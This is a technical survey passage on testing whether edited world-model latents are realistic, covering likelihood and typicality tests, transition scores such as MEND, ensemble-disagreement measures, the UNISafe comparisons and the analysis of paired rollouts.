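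However, the length of s can be misleading. The latents of a rotating block form a ring, and at its centre the pulls from all sides cancel, so s is zero and the unrealistic latent passes. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) tested the length of the gradient as a detector on eight pairs of image datasets. With diffusion models, the AUROC ranged from 0.001 to 0.919. Reversing the detector's ranking would raise the lowest AUROC to 0.999 but reduce the highest to 0.081.

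A diffusion model is a score network trained at many noise levels, and it can also give log p(z). To compute it, the researcher follows the learned gradients from the latent to pure noise and adds up how much the space expands or contracts along the way. This treats the model as a continuous-time normalising flow.

### When a high likelihood is a warning

In high dimensions, a rule that rejects latents whose likelihood is too low can still accept latents that would almost never occur in the data.

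The log density of a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian is a constant minus half the squared length of the vector. A sample's squared length is the sum of 1,000 independent terms, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 45. The zero vector has a squared length of 0, so its log density is about 500 nats higher than that of a typical sample. But fewer than one sample in a million has a squared length below 800, because probability is density times volume and the region near zero has almost no volume.

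A Gaussian density model therefore gives the highest likelihood of all to the reference mean, which also has the best possible Mahalanobis score.

Nalisnick's group showed in 2018 that trained models have a similar problem. They trained Glow, a flow, on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and held-out CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Glow therefore assigned the higher likelihood to the house numbers, by about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values in an image. A VAE and an autoregressive model also assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers. A flow trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10.

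The flow never generated anything like a house number, which suggested an explanation. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that samples come from a "typical set", which need not include the points of highest density. Their test rejects likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low. For a single latent, the score is

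|−log p(z) − H|,

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. In the Gaussian example, the zero vector scores 500, while about 95% of samples score below 45.

The test works much better on batches, for which it averages −log p before subtracting H. With the flow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and all batches of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of in-distribution batches. The test may therefore be weak on a single edited latent, but a researcher can apply the same edit to latents from 25 different trajectories and test them as a batch. Even large batches don't always help. A flow trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR-10 photographs nearly the same likelihoods as faces, so the test could not separate them.

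*Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) extends the idea by checking whether several statistics of a model are typical, not just its likelihood. For a flow, a researcher could calibrate the two terms of the change-of-variables formula separately. In the 2018 experiment, the Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers, as it should be, but the volume term was higher by a larger amount.

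### Is the model wrong, or the test?

Researchers disagree about why likelihood fails at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) generalises the typicality test and argues that a failed likelihood test doesn't by itself show that the density model is miscalibrated. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) attributes the failure to the density model, and points out that the typical set is an arbitrary choice because other sets of the same size contain at least as much probability.

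They also show that a small model error can make impossible states more likely than valid ones. Suppose there are a million equally likely valid states and ten thousand impossible ones. If a model moves 1% of the probability to the impossible states, spread evenly, each of them becomes more likely than any valid state. The model's average log-likelihood on valid data falls only from −13.816 to −13.826, a drop too small to notice during training.

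Kamkari and colleagues explain how a model can assign such high densities to states it never generates. Unfamiliar data that vary in fewer directions than the training data can lie in a region of high density but tiny volume. They therefore also estimate a point's local intrinsic dimension, which is the number of directions in which it can move while staying in the high-density region. They reject the point if either this number or its likelihood is low. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, adding this estimate raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 against house numbers, but only from 0.391 to 0.655 against celebrity faces. An edit that overwrites much of a latent with constants might cause the same problem, because the result can vary in fewer directions.

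*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that even a perfect density model can't guarantee correct detection of out-of-distribution points, because density depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose a ball's position x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. An encoder that outputs x² instead of x keeps the same information, but the density becomes 1/(2x), which is 5 at x = 0.1 and about 0.56 at x = 0.9. The density is now nine times lower at the second position, although the ball is still equally likely to be near either one. World-model latents are learned coordinates, so a low density partly reflects the encoder.

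*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that ranking by low density is optimal if the bad cases are spread uniformly over the latent space. Edits usually follow a few probe directions, so they don't meet this condition.

Fitting the reference data better may not improve detection. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) modelled an image classifier's features with one Gaussian per class, then gradually replaced the covariances with the identity matrix. The fit worsened, but detection steadily improved. They argue that a detector needs the ratio of a point's density among bad cases to its density among normal ones. This ratio doesn't depend on the coordinates, but it can't be estimated from normal data alone.

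A researcher who edits latents knows something about the bad cases, and so could train a classifier to separate reference latents from deliberately bad edits. Li and colleagues tried something similar for images by adding an "unfamiliar" class, but it worked only for objects that resembled that class's training examples. A classifier trained on random edits may therefore miss a subtle swap of velocities.

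Much of this evidence comes from raw pixels, and likelihood seems to work better on encoded representations. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained diffusion models on the features of pretrained image encoders. With DINOv2, the family of encoders that DINO-WM uses, the likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.932 over four sets of unfamiliar images, and nearest-neighbour distance had 0.931. With another encoder, MAE, they reached only 0.638 and 0.666 respectively. The choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice of score. Training took about 12 minutes on one graphics card, so computing time is no obstacle, but a density model still has to outperform nearest-neighbour distance.

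### States and transitions

The densities so far all model a single state, p(z), so they can't detect an ordinary state that appears at the wrong moment. Detecting one requires a transition density, either p(z′ | z), the density of the next latent given the current one, or p(z′ | z, a), which also conditions on the action.

Suppose the ball is at x = 0.30 with velocity 0.05. Before it moves, the agent can do nothing or push it left or right, which changes its velocity by 0.02. The agent pushes right.

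| Next latent (x, v_x) | p(z′) | p(z′ \| z) | p(z′ \| z, push right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.37, 0.07) | ordinary | possible | correct |
| (0.33, 0.03) | ordinary | possible, after a push to the left | impossible |
| (0.90, 0.05) | ordinary | impossible | impossible |
| (0.35, 2.50) | never occurs | impossible | impossible |

A state density detects only the case in the last row. To learn a transition density, the researcher gives the flow or score network the current latent as an extra input and trains it on recorded pairs of successive latents.

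An edit affects two transitions. Scoring the step from the previous latent to the edited one tests continuity, which many edits break on purpose. Scoring the step from the edited latent to the world model's next prediction is often more informative, because it tests whether the environment could do what the world model predicts. But the transition model was trained only on steps that start from real latents, so if the edited latent is far from all of them, its output is unreliable too. For this reason, it makes sense to check p(z) for the edited latent first.

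Dreamer's prior is also a transition density, but it is part of the world model under test and shares its mistakes. A separately trained density model is a more independent check, but it can still miss an untried action if the action barely changes the dynamics model's prediction, as in Yu and colleagues' driving experiment.

### A reconstruction penalty in a planner: WM-VAE

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, used a state score to keep a planner away from unfamiliar predictions. Their system, WM-VAE, adds a variational autoencoder to DINO-WM and trains it on latents from the same images as the world model. The planner samples many action sequences, predicts where each leads, and gives each a cost:

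L = L_g + w Σᵢ L_r(zᵢ).

L_g is the squared error between the final predicted latent and the latent of a goal image, L_r is the autoencoder's reconstruction error for each predicted latent, and w is the weight of the penalty. The planner then samples new sequences near those with the lowest objective values and repeats the process.

In the three simulated tasks, a robot arm pushes a pile of particles, pushes a rope, or grabs and places a cloth. Jing and Boularias deliberately used small training sets of random actions, with 100 trajectories for the particles and the cloth and 1,000 for the rope. They treated the final arrangement and the goal as point clouds, measured the Chamfer distance between them, and averaged it over five scenes per task. A lower distance is better, and a weight of 0 is plain DINO-WM.

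| Task | w = 0 | w = 0.125 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.375 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

The main results use the best weight for each task, which reduces the distance by 7% for the particles, 27% for the rope and 42% for the cloth. Choosing the weight this way makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would be on new scenes. The smallest penalty made the particle task worse than no penalty, and the cloth result got much worse between weights of 0.25 and 0.375 before it improved again. With five scenes per task, some of this unevenness is probably noise.

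The penalty still helped in 11 of the 12 combinations of task and non-zero weight, so the reconstruction error evidently gives some indication of where predictions are unreliable. Jing and Boularias measured only planning results, so it is unknown how well the error would detect a single bad latent. They suggest that a large penalty outweighs the goal, and note that the method discourages visits to any unseen state, including useful ones. Because the error scores each state separately, it would also miss a prediction in which the rope jumps from one familiar position to another.

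### A transition score: MEND

MEND, by Alrasheed and colleagues, scores the transition instead. It is a score network with 10.3 million parameters, trained on real pairs of successive latents from about 500 trajectories and not on the world model's predictions. At test time it takes the current latent and the predicted next latent as input, and the squared length of its output is the detection score.

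Alrasheed and colleagues tested it on two DINO-WM navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze. Both tasks are deterministic, so the researchers could compare each prediction with the latent of the real next frame. They labelled predictions with above-median error as incorrect, so half are labelled incorrect however good the model is.

| Task | AUROC, MEND | AUROC, diagonal Gaussian | Localisation, MEND |
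|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.801 | 0.648 | 0.712 |
| PointMaze | 0.691 | 0.631 | 0.874 |

MEND beats the Gaussian clearly on Wall and slightly on PointMaze. Alrasheed and colleagues conclude that detection requires modelling several possible successors instead of a single cluster. The comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because MEND also receives the current latent, while the Gaussian models states on their own. A Gaussian fitted to transitions might have come closer to MEND's performance.

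The localisation column gives a score for how well MEND finds the wrong parts of a latent. The length of MEND's output for each of DINO-WM's image-patch tokens gives a map of suspected errors, which is scored by the area under the precision-recall curve. Random guessing would score 0.50. PointMaze has the weaker detection but the better localisation, because its errors are concentrated in a few tokens. Localisation stayed about as good deep into a rollout, when the total error had more than doubled. If an edit is meant to move only the ball, such a map could show whether the problem is at the ball or somewhere the edit should not have changed.

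Since MEND's score ignores the action, Alrasheed and colleagues also tested the missing part. By Bayes' rule,

p(z′ | z, a) ∝ p(z′ | z) · p(a | z, z′),

where the second factor is the probability of the action given the two latents. They estimated it with a network that infers the action from the transition and compares it with the real one. On Wall, its AUROC was 0.490, no better than chance. Giving the action directly to the score network didn't help either, with an AUROC of 0.799. Their explanation is that the world model receives the action as an input, so even its wrong predictions usually fit the action. The term might do better on models that ignore the action, a failure that Hansen and Wang observed in their own world model.

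MEND can also correct a prediction by moving it along the network's output. One correction reduced the latent error by 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze, and it improved nearly every prediction. In a rollout, the effect of a single correction soon vanished, but correcting every step lowered the error on Wall by 8.2% after one step and 3.5% after nine.

Alrasheed and colleagues attribute these small gains to the direction of the errors. Part of an error takes the latent off the set of reachable states, and the network can reduce that part. The rest moves it along the set, to another state that could have followed. If the agent pushes the ball right and the model predicts (0.33, 0.03), the prediction is wrong, but a push to the left would have produced exactly that state. No score based on p(z′) or p(z′ | z) can detect this part of the error. In a deterministic world, a perfect p(z′ | z, a)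 could, but it would have to predict the next state perfectly, so a researcher who had it would not need the original world model.

This limit is especially important for edits because a good edit should change the latent while keeping it realistic. If a researcher asks for a velocity of 0.07 and the edit produces a realistic latent with a velocity of 0.03, a density model will accept it. A separate measurement, such as an independent probe or a comparison with the native counterfactual, is needed to check that the ball has the requested velocity. Applying MEND's correction to an edited latent is also risky because it could undo part of the intended change along with the error.

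## Disagreement between an ensemble of dynamics models

Even if a latent resembles the training data, the dynamics model may not have had enough data to learn what happens next. Ensemble disagreement tests this more directly by comparing several networks' predictions of the latent that follows the edited one.

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) used this score to guide exploration. Its agent, Plan2Explore, collected real data in situations where five small networks disagreed, which brought their predictions closer together. The agent saw no task reward while exploring, but policies trained afterwards in its world model did almost as well as a Dreamer agent that had rewards throughout, which suggests that disagreement helped it find useful data. A researcher who edits latents uses the same score in the opposite way, to find edits on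 which the networks agree.

### Building the ensemble

For an edited latent, the steps are:

1. Freeze the world model and encode recorded trajectories into triples (z, a, z′) of latent, action and next latent.
2. Train K networks on these triples, each from different random initial weights. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate of z′.
3. Give every network the edited latent and a stated action.
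4. Measure how far the K predictions differ.
5. Score held-out transitions in the same way and take a threshold from them.

Seo and colleagues built UNISafe's detector this way, with ten networks for the simulated car and five for each robot task. Each network has five fully connected layers and is trained to minimise the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which for one coordinate amounts to (z′ − μ)²/σ² + ln σ². The first term penalises error in the mean, and the second keeps the variance from growing without limit.

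The ball and its shadow show why the initial weights matter. Suppose the ball is at rest and the shadow is always in the same place as the ball. A linear network predicts the ball's next position as w_b·b + w_s·s, where b and s are the current positions of the ball and shadow. Because b and s are equal in all the training data, the data determine only the sum of the two weights, which must be 1. Starting from different initial weights, one network may learn weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and another 0.3 and 0.7. Both predict 1 for the latent (1, 1), but for the edited latent (1, −1) they predict 0.6 and −0.4. This disagreement reveals that the edit broke the correlation, even though neither network was trained on an example where ball and shadow differ.

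Training ensemble members on different data can make them differ more. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) trains each of five prediction heads on its own bootstrap sample, drawn with replacement from the full dataset. For world-model latents, it makes sense to draw whole trajectories rather than single steps, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical.

Five networks give only a rough estimate of disagreement. If their predictions for one coordinate are Gaussian, the standard error of the estimated variance is about 70% of the true variance, and with ten networks it is about 47%. Averaging over coordinates reduces this error, but by less than the number of coordinates suggests, because errors in different coordinates are often correlated. A small rise in disagreement after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited latent is out of distribution.

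The alternative is to give the world model itself several dynamics models. Seo and colleagues decided against this because the networks would have to learn to predict latents that keep changing while the world model trains. A separate ensemble is also much smaller than most world models. Theirs predicts the next latent and its uncertainty in under 0.1 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

If the world model has a memory, the networks need it as an input. Seo and colleagues concatenate Dreamer's 512-dimensional memory h with the stochastic part z. If h and z conflict, the networks may then disagree, because they weren't trained on such a pair. The networks don't have to predict the whole state. Berger and colleagues train theirs to predict only the next memory, which the world model computes deterministically from the current state and action.

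### Choosing the action

An ensemble scores a transition, so an edited latent has a separate score for each action. The recordings may cover some actions well at a given latent and others hardly at all, as in the driving data of Yu and colleagues. The networks may then agree about a push to the left but disagree about a push to the right. If a researcher tests the edited latent with the left push and then starts a rollout with the right push, they have not tested the rollout's first transition.

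The disagreement test should use the actions that the model will receive in the experiment. If the agent's policy chooses them, an edit can change the action as well as the latent, and either change can raise the disagreement. Three scores help separate the causes: the original latent with its original action, the edited latent with the original action, and the edited latent with the new action. If only the last score is high, the disagreement comes from the new action or its combination with the edited latent.

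When there are only a few actions, such as the simulated car's three steering commands, the researcher can test them all. If the researcher keeps the largest of the three scores for the edited latent, they should do the same for each calibration latent. Otherwise the threshold will be too low, because the largest of three scores is usually higher than one picked at random.

The ensemble only predicts what follows the edited latent, so its disagreement can't reveal a break in continuity with the previous state. The density of the transition into the edited latent tests for such a break.

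### Variance and divergence

The simplest measure of disagreement is the variance of the networks' means. For one coordinate, Sekar and colleagues compute

D(z, a) = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (μₖ − μ̄)²,

where μₖ is the mean that network k predicts and μ̄ is the average of these means. A researcher can average D over the coordinates to get a single score.

*Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) uses a standard identity to relate D to the two kinds of uncertainty. The total variance of the ensemble's combined prediction is the average of the networks' own variances, which is aleatoric, plus the variance of their means, which is epistemic. So D excludes the noise that the networks predict. Noise still affects D indirectly, because the average of a random outcome is harder to estimate from limited recordings. If a bumper kicks the ball at random, networks trained on few kicks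 will estimate different averages. Sekar and colleagues point out that this difference disappears with enough data. Seo and colleagues object that in practice the variance of the means mixes the two kinds of uncertainty.

They instead use the Jensen-Rényi divergence, which Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018) had applied to ensembles of dynamics models in *Model-Based Active Exploration*. It is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions, where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If every network predicts the same noisy outcome, the two terms are high but equal, so the divergence is zero. Shyam and colleagues derive this kind of score as an information gain, meaning how much observing the next state is expected to reduce uncertainty about which network is right.

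The usual entropy has no exact formula for a mixture of Gaussians. Rényi's entropy of order 2, −ln ∫ p(x)² dx, does have one. With C_i for the covariance that network i predicts, the divergence is

J = −ln[(1/K²) Σᵢⱼ G_ij] + (1/K) Σᵢ ln G_ii,

where

G_ij = |C_i + C_j|^(−1/2) exp(−½ (μ_i − μ_j)ᵀ(C_i + C_j)⁻¹(μ_i − μ_j)).

Take two networks that each predict one coordinate with variance 1, and let their means be m apart. Then G₁₁ and G₂₂ are both 1/√2, and G₁₂ is exp(−m²/4)/√2. The factors of 1/√2 cancel, which leaves

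J = −ln((1 + exp(−m²/4))/2).

This is 0 when m = 0 and 0.38 when m = 2. As m grows, it approaches ln 2 (about 0.69), because the next state can at most reveal which of the two networks was right. If both networks have a standard deviation of σ instead of 1, m/σ replaces m in the formula.

| Distance between means | Each network's standard deviation | Variance of means | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
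| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1 | 50 | 0.69 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.38 |

The second and third rows show the advantage of the divergence. A difference of 2 is substantial when the standard deviation of the noise is 1 and negligible when it is 10, but the variance of the means is 2 in both cases.

In the last row, the networks place the ball within 2% of a box width of each other, but the divergence is as high as in the second row because both predict very little noise. Shyam and colleagues noticed this problem in deterministic environments and addressed it by moving every predicted variance most of the way towards a fixed upper limit. With a limit of 1 and their setting, which keeps a tenth of each variance's original distance from the limit, the divergence in the last row falls almost to zero.

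A mistake in the training loss can make the predicted variances useless. Singh (2026) examined the released code for RWM-U, a learned simulator of a four-legged robot, in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*. The training loss is the squared error of a random sample from the predicted Gaussian. On average this equals (μ − y)² + σ², where y is the correct value, so the loss is lowest when σ is zero. In the released model, σ was 1,827 times smaller than the error at the first step. RWM-U's own penalty uses the standard deviation of the ensemble members' means, which avoids the problem, but in a divergence computed from these variances, tiny differences would count as total disagreement.

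The divergence also can't exceed ln K for K networks. In a latent with many coordinates, small differences add up and quickly bring it to that limit. If two networks differ by 0.1 standard deviations in each of 192 coordinates, the divergence is 0.21. If they differ by 0.3, it is 0.68, almost the maximum of ln 2. At that point the divergence can't distinguish a bad edit from a far worse one, and if normal latents already score near the maximum, no threshold will separate them from bad edits. The variance of the means has no upper limit, so it's worth computing both.

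The order-2 score can fall slightly below zero when the networks predict very different amounts of noise. For example, the score is −0.09 for two networks that predict the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A negative score is therefore not evidence of unusually good agreement.

### Errors that all the networks share

Neither measure can detect an error that every network makes. If network k's error is c + uₖ, where c is common to all the networks and uₖ is its own, then the difference between two networks' predictions is uᵢ − uⱼ, and c cancels. When two networks predict the same wrong distribution, the variance and divergence are both zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes this argument for ensembles of judges that score responses, and concludes that disagreement can't identify a common error without an external reference or further assumptions. For an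 edited latent, that reference could be a simulator or the native counterfactual.

The training method can cause all the networks to make the same error. In the shadow example, suppose training also favours small weights, as many training methods do. The smallest pair of weights that sums to 1 is 0.5 and 0.5, so every network learns that pair, whatever its initial weights. For the edited latent (1, −1), they all predict 0, although the resting ball will stay at 1, so disagreement no longer detects this edit.

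Networks trained on frozen latents also share the encoder. If it encodes an unfamiliar maze as a familiar one, their predictions may agree perfectly but describe the wrong maze.

RWM-U's five ensemble members share even more, because they are small output heads on one recurrent network. Singh found that 89% of each member's parameters are identical to those of the others. If a Gaussian prediction is well calibrated, 68% of errors fall within one standard deviation, but at the first step of the released model, only 16% fell within one standard deviation of the ensemble's means.

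Singh also trained new ensembles and tested them on four held-out trajectories. With a shared network, the mean squared error was 7.6 times what the disagreement implied, compared with 2.6 times for five independent networks. Independent training seems to help, but those ensembles also had 3.5 times as many parameters, and four trajectories are too few for a firm comparison.

Trajectories with higher disagreement still tended to have larger errors in the released model, with a rank correlation of 0.83 across 20 trajectories at the first step. Comparing an edit's disagreement with that of normal latents is therefore safer than reading it as the size of the likely error.

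### What UNISafe's comparison found

Seo and colleagues compared several detectors on the simulated car, using 1,000 training trajectories that never enter the forbidden area. They set every detector's threshold using the same held-out trajectories. With each detector, they trained a safety function that classifies states as safe or unsafe, accounting for whether the car can still turn away, and checked the results against the exact safety values.

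| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Unsafe states accepted | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen-Rényi divergence | 0.94 | 4.9% | 96.7% |
| Variance of means | 0.93 | 2.8% | 93.8% |
| Ensemble inside the world model | 0.91 | 2.4% | 92.5% |
| Flow on latent and action | 0.92 | 12.3% | 76.9% |
| Largest predicted noise | 0.83 | 11.9% | 79.0% |
| Flow on latent alone | 0.77 | 43.8% | 64.0% |

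The largest gap is between the flow that takes only the latent as input and the flow that also takes actions. After the predicted car jumps out of the forbidden area, its latent looks normal, so the latent-only flow does not flag it, but the flow with actions can still flag the transition. This result supports scoring latent-action pairs, with or without an ensemble.

The divergence does only slightly better than plain variance. It accepted slightly more unsafe states than variance but rejected fewer safe ones. Seo and colleagues note that the car involves little aleatoric uncertainty, so subtracting it can't make much difference. The flow on latent and action comes close to both in balanced accuracy, but many more of its runs ended in failure, which fits the larger share of unsafe states it accepted.

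The block-pulling task has more complicated contacts and a larger latent. Seo and colleagues ran a DreamerV3 policy on this task from 1,000 random starting positions, with and without the safety filter.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| With variance of means | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| With largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% |
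| With flow | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| With divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The divergence gave the most successes, but plain variance gave slightly fewer failures. With variance, over a quarter of the runs never finished, and the filter overrode 51% of actions, compared with 38% with the divergence. So the divergence's advantage here is rejecting fewer useful actions. For edited latents, this would mean fewer false alarms on realistic ones, though Seo and colleagues didn't test any.

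The detectors don't rank in the same order for every world model. In Yu and colleagues' driving experiment, ensemble disagreement did worse than both a density model and nearest-neighbour distance.

An unfamiliar appearance doesn't necessarily cause disagreement. When Seo and colleagues changed the colour of the target block in the Jenga task, the uncertainty of the filter's chosen actions stayed below the threshold. A much larger change to the images pushed it above the threshold and stopped the robot. The colour result is reasonable for a test of dynamics, since a block's colour doesn't affect how it slides, but it means low disagreement doesn't show that every part of an edited latent is typical.

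Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a separate ensemble may not reflect the world model's own uncertainty. The ensemble estimates how well new networks can learn the transitions, but the researcher will run the rollout with the original dynamics model. That model may make strange predictions at an edited latent even when all the new networks agree. Comparing its prediction with theirs is a simple precaution. If five networks predict that the ball is between 0.36 and 0.38 and the world model predicts 0.60, the networks' agreement is no reason to trust the world model.

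They also warn that Gaussian predictions may be unsuitable when several distinct outcomes are possible. Suppose a bumper sends the ball one unit left or one unit right with equal probability. Well-trained Gaussian networks will all predict a mean of zero with a standard deviation of 1. Their disagreement is rightly zero, because more data would not help, even though the ball never reaches the mean position they predict.

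### Familiar and unfamiliar behaviour

Edited latents may lie far from the training data, so disagreement needs to rank prediction errors there too. Vakalis tested this on a simulated running task with PreJEPA, a model that predicts future features of the frozen DINOv2 image encoder. The ensemble had five predictors trained from different random initial weights. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 when the runner followed the task policy, but only 0.027 when it moved at random, with a 95% interval that included zero.

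Vakalis then varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, moving each in stages away from the policy's usual behaviour. The correlation weakened in both cases. An edit can cause either kind of change, since it alters the state directly and may lead the policy to choose unusual actions.

Despite the near-zero correlation, disagreement might have been high for all the predictions during random movement, without indicating which were worst. In that case, a threshold could still reject them all, much as UNISafe rejects transitions into an area without data, but a researcher could not use the scores to choose the best of several unusual edits. A threshold is also unreliable once a rollout is under way, because disagreement can fall while the error grows, as Berger and colleagues found.

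An obvious remedy is to combine disagreement with distance from the training data. Vakalis converted disagreement to a percentile and averaged it with a distance score. On PreJEPA, this raised the overall rank correlation with error by 0.024. Vakalis then applied the same formula, without refitting, to three new runs each of LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, a world model that also learns from task rewards.

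| Score | Rank correlation, TD-MPC2 | Rank correlation, LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement alone | 0.776 | 0.417 |
| Disagreement and distance combined | 0.756 | 0.388 |
| Distance alone | 0.521 | 0.140 |

On both models, the combined score was slightly but reliably worse than disagreement alone. Distance was much worse at ranking errors, so giving it half the weight apparently added more noise than information. Vakalis recommends using disagreement by default and retesting any added distance term on each new model family.

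This evidence comes from one task and one way of combining the scores. A researcher could instead first reject latents that are too far from the reference set, then use disagreement to judge only the rest. Vakalis didn't test that rule, but it would fit the finding that disagreement is most informative near the training data.

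## Tracking the scores along a rollout

An edited latent can pass every test at the moment of the edit and still lead to a bad prediction ten steps later. A researcher can compute the same scores at every step of a rollout, but they are hard to interpret without scores from a second rollout that starts from the unedited latent.

### Running a pair of rollouts

1. Choose a sequence of actions, usually the one from the recording that supplied the original latent.
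2. Start one rollout from the original latent and one from the edited latent, with the same actions and the same random seed.
3. At every step, compute each score for both rollouts, and the distance between their latents.
4. Use independent probes to read the edited quantity and a few quantities that the edit should leave alone.
5. Repeat with 20 or more seeds and plot the averages and their spread.
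6. Do the same with random edits of the same length and, if possible, with the native counterfactual.

Suppose the ball starts at x = 0.30 and an edit raises its velocity from 0.05 to 0.07. The original rollout puts the ball at 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45, and the edited one puts it at 0.37, 0.44 and 0.51. The gap should grow, so its increase from 0.02 to 0.06 isn't an error. The native counterfactual shows how the gap should change at each step.

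Dreamer samples a new code at every step, so the distance between the edited and original rollouts depends partly on the random seeds. If both rollouts use the same random draws, an edit of size zero gives a distance of exactly zero. But a tiny edit can change one sampled class, after which the rollouts may separate as far as two unedited rollouts with different seeds. The distance between two such unedited rollouts is therefore a useful noise level. If the edited rollout is no further than this from the original, a single pair shows no lasting effect, although an average over many seeds might still reveal one.

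Separate thresholds for each step are useful here too, because disagreement can rise with depth even in ordinary imagined rollouts. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) found this on all four of their benchmarks in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*. Even if each threshold correctly flags 5% of normal rollouts at its step, a normal 50-step rollout will be flagged 2.5 times on average. If the steps were independent, 92% of normal rollouts would be flagged at least once, so one flagged step is no reason to reject an edit.

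Reusing the recorded actions keeps differences in actions out of the comparison, but those actions suited the original scene. The original ball reaches the wall at step 14 and the faster, edited one at step 10, so a push meant to come just before the bounce now comes after it. Berger and colleagues note that replaying fixed actions tends to create such mismatches. If disagreement rises late in the edited rollout, it's worth running a third rollout in which the agent's policy chooses the actions from the edited state.

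### Reading the curves

If a score stays high in both the edited and unedited rollouts, the scene was difficult before the edit. If it stays high only in the edited one, the edit probably moved the latent away from the reference states and the dynamics model didn't bring it back. Even then, the prediction may still be useful. *VPFlow* (2026) trains a world model to predict how valuable a state is for reaching a goal. In a maze task, it reports that imagined latents left the usual trajectories and had large errors, but the predicted values were more accurate than those of a model trained to predict latents, and the agent reached its goal. An experiment about one quantity should therefore check whether that quantity is predicted accurately before discarding the rollout.

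A score that starts normal and rises later often means that an ordinary state led to an unusual one. In the example, the bounce alone may explain a rise at step 10, so the fair comparison is with the score at the original rollout's bounce at step 14. If the score at the edited rollout's bounce is much higher, the recordings may contain few bounces at that speed.

Accumulated error is another possible cause. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) relates it to L, the largest factor by which one step of the model can enlarge the difference between two latents. If each step adds an error of at most ε, the error after k steps is at most

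ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1)).

With ε = 0.01 and L = 1, the error is at most 0.12 after 12 steps and 0.5 after 50. With L = 1.1, it is at most 0.21 after 12 steps and 11.6 after 50. The actual error may be much smaller.

A score that starts high and falls is the hardest pattern to interpret, because it has at least three explanations.

| What happened to the edit | Distance between the rollouts | Probe for the edited quantity | Simulator or native counterfactual |
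|---|---|---|---|
| The model absorbed it: the unrealistic part faded and the requested change remained | Develops as in the native counterfactual | Shows the requested change | Agrees with the rollout |
| The model erased it | Falls to the noise level | Returns to the original value | Still shows the change |
| The rollout moved to a familiar but wrong state | Usually stays above the noise level | May show almost anything | Disagrees with the rollout |

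The distance and the probe usually identify an erased edit. They can't reliably separate the other two cases without an external reference, because a rollout can keep the requested velocity and still put the ball in the wrong place.

Rollouts sometimes merge correctly. If the floor slopes towards a single hole, a fast ball and a slow ball end up in the same place. An edit to one ball may also correctly change another after they collide. Liu and Chen therefore require stability only in quantities that the change should leave unaffected. They also check that the model can continue the native counterfactual before they judge any edit. If it can't, the edit may not be the cause of a bad rollout from the edited latent.

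Kwon, Delavari and Nam, in *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, tracked a probe in this way, though without edits. In a driving simulator, their probe detected obstacles with an AUROC of 0.85 from posterior states, but this fell to 0.71 over 15 imagined steps. Ensemble disagreement predicted the presence of an obstacle little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52. They conclude that the dynamics model loses the information, since the probe stays the same. However, imagined states might encode obstacles in a form that a probe fitted to posterior states can't detect. Refitting the probe on imagined states would test this. The study used only one training seed.

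### When all differences fade

Two rollouts can also merge because the dynamics model shrinks every difference between them. *LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) points out that training on short clips hardly penalises this. If a model shrinks differences by 1% per step, about 92% of a difference remains after the eight steps of a training clip, but only about 60% after 50 steps.

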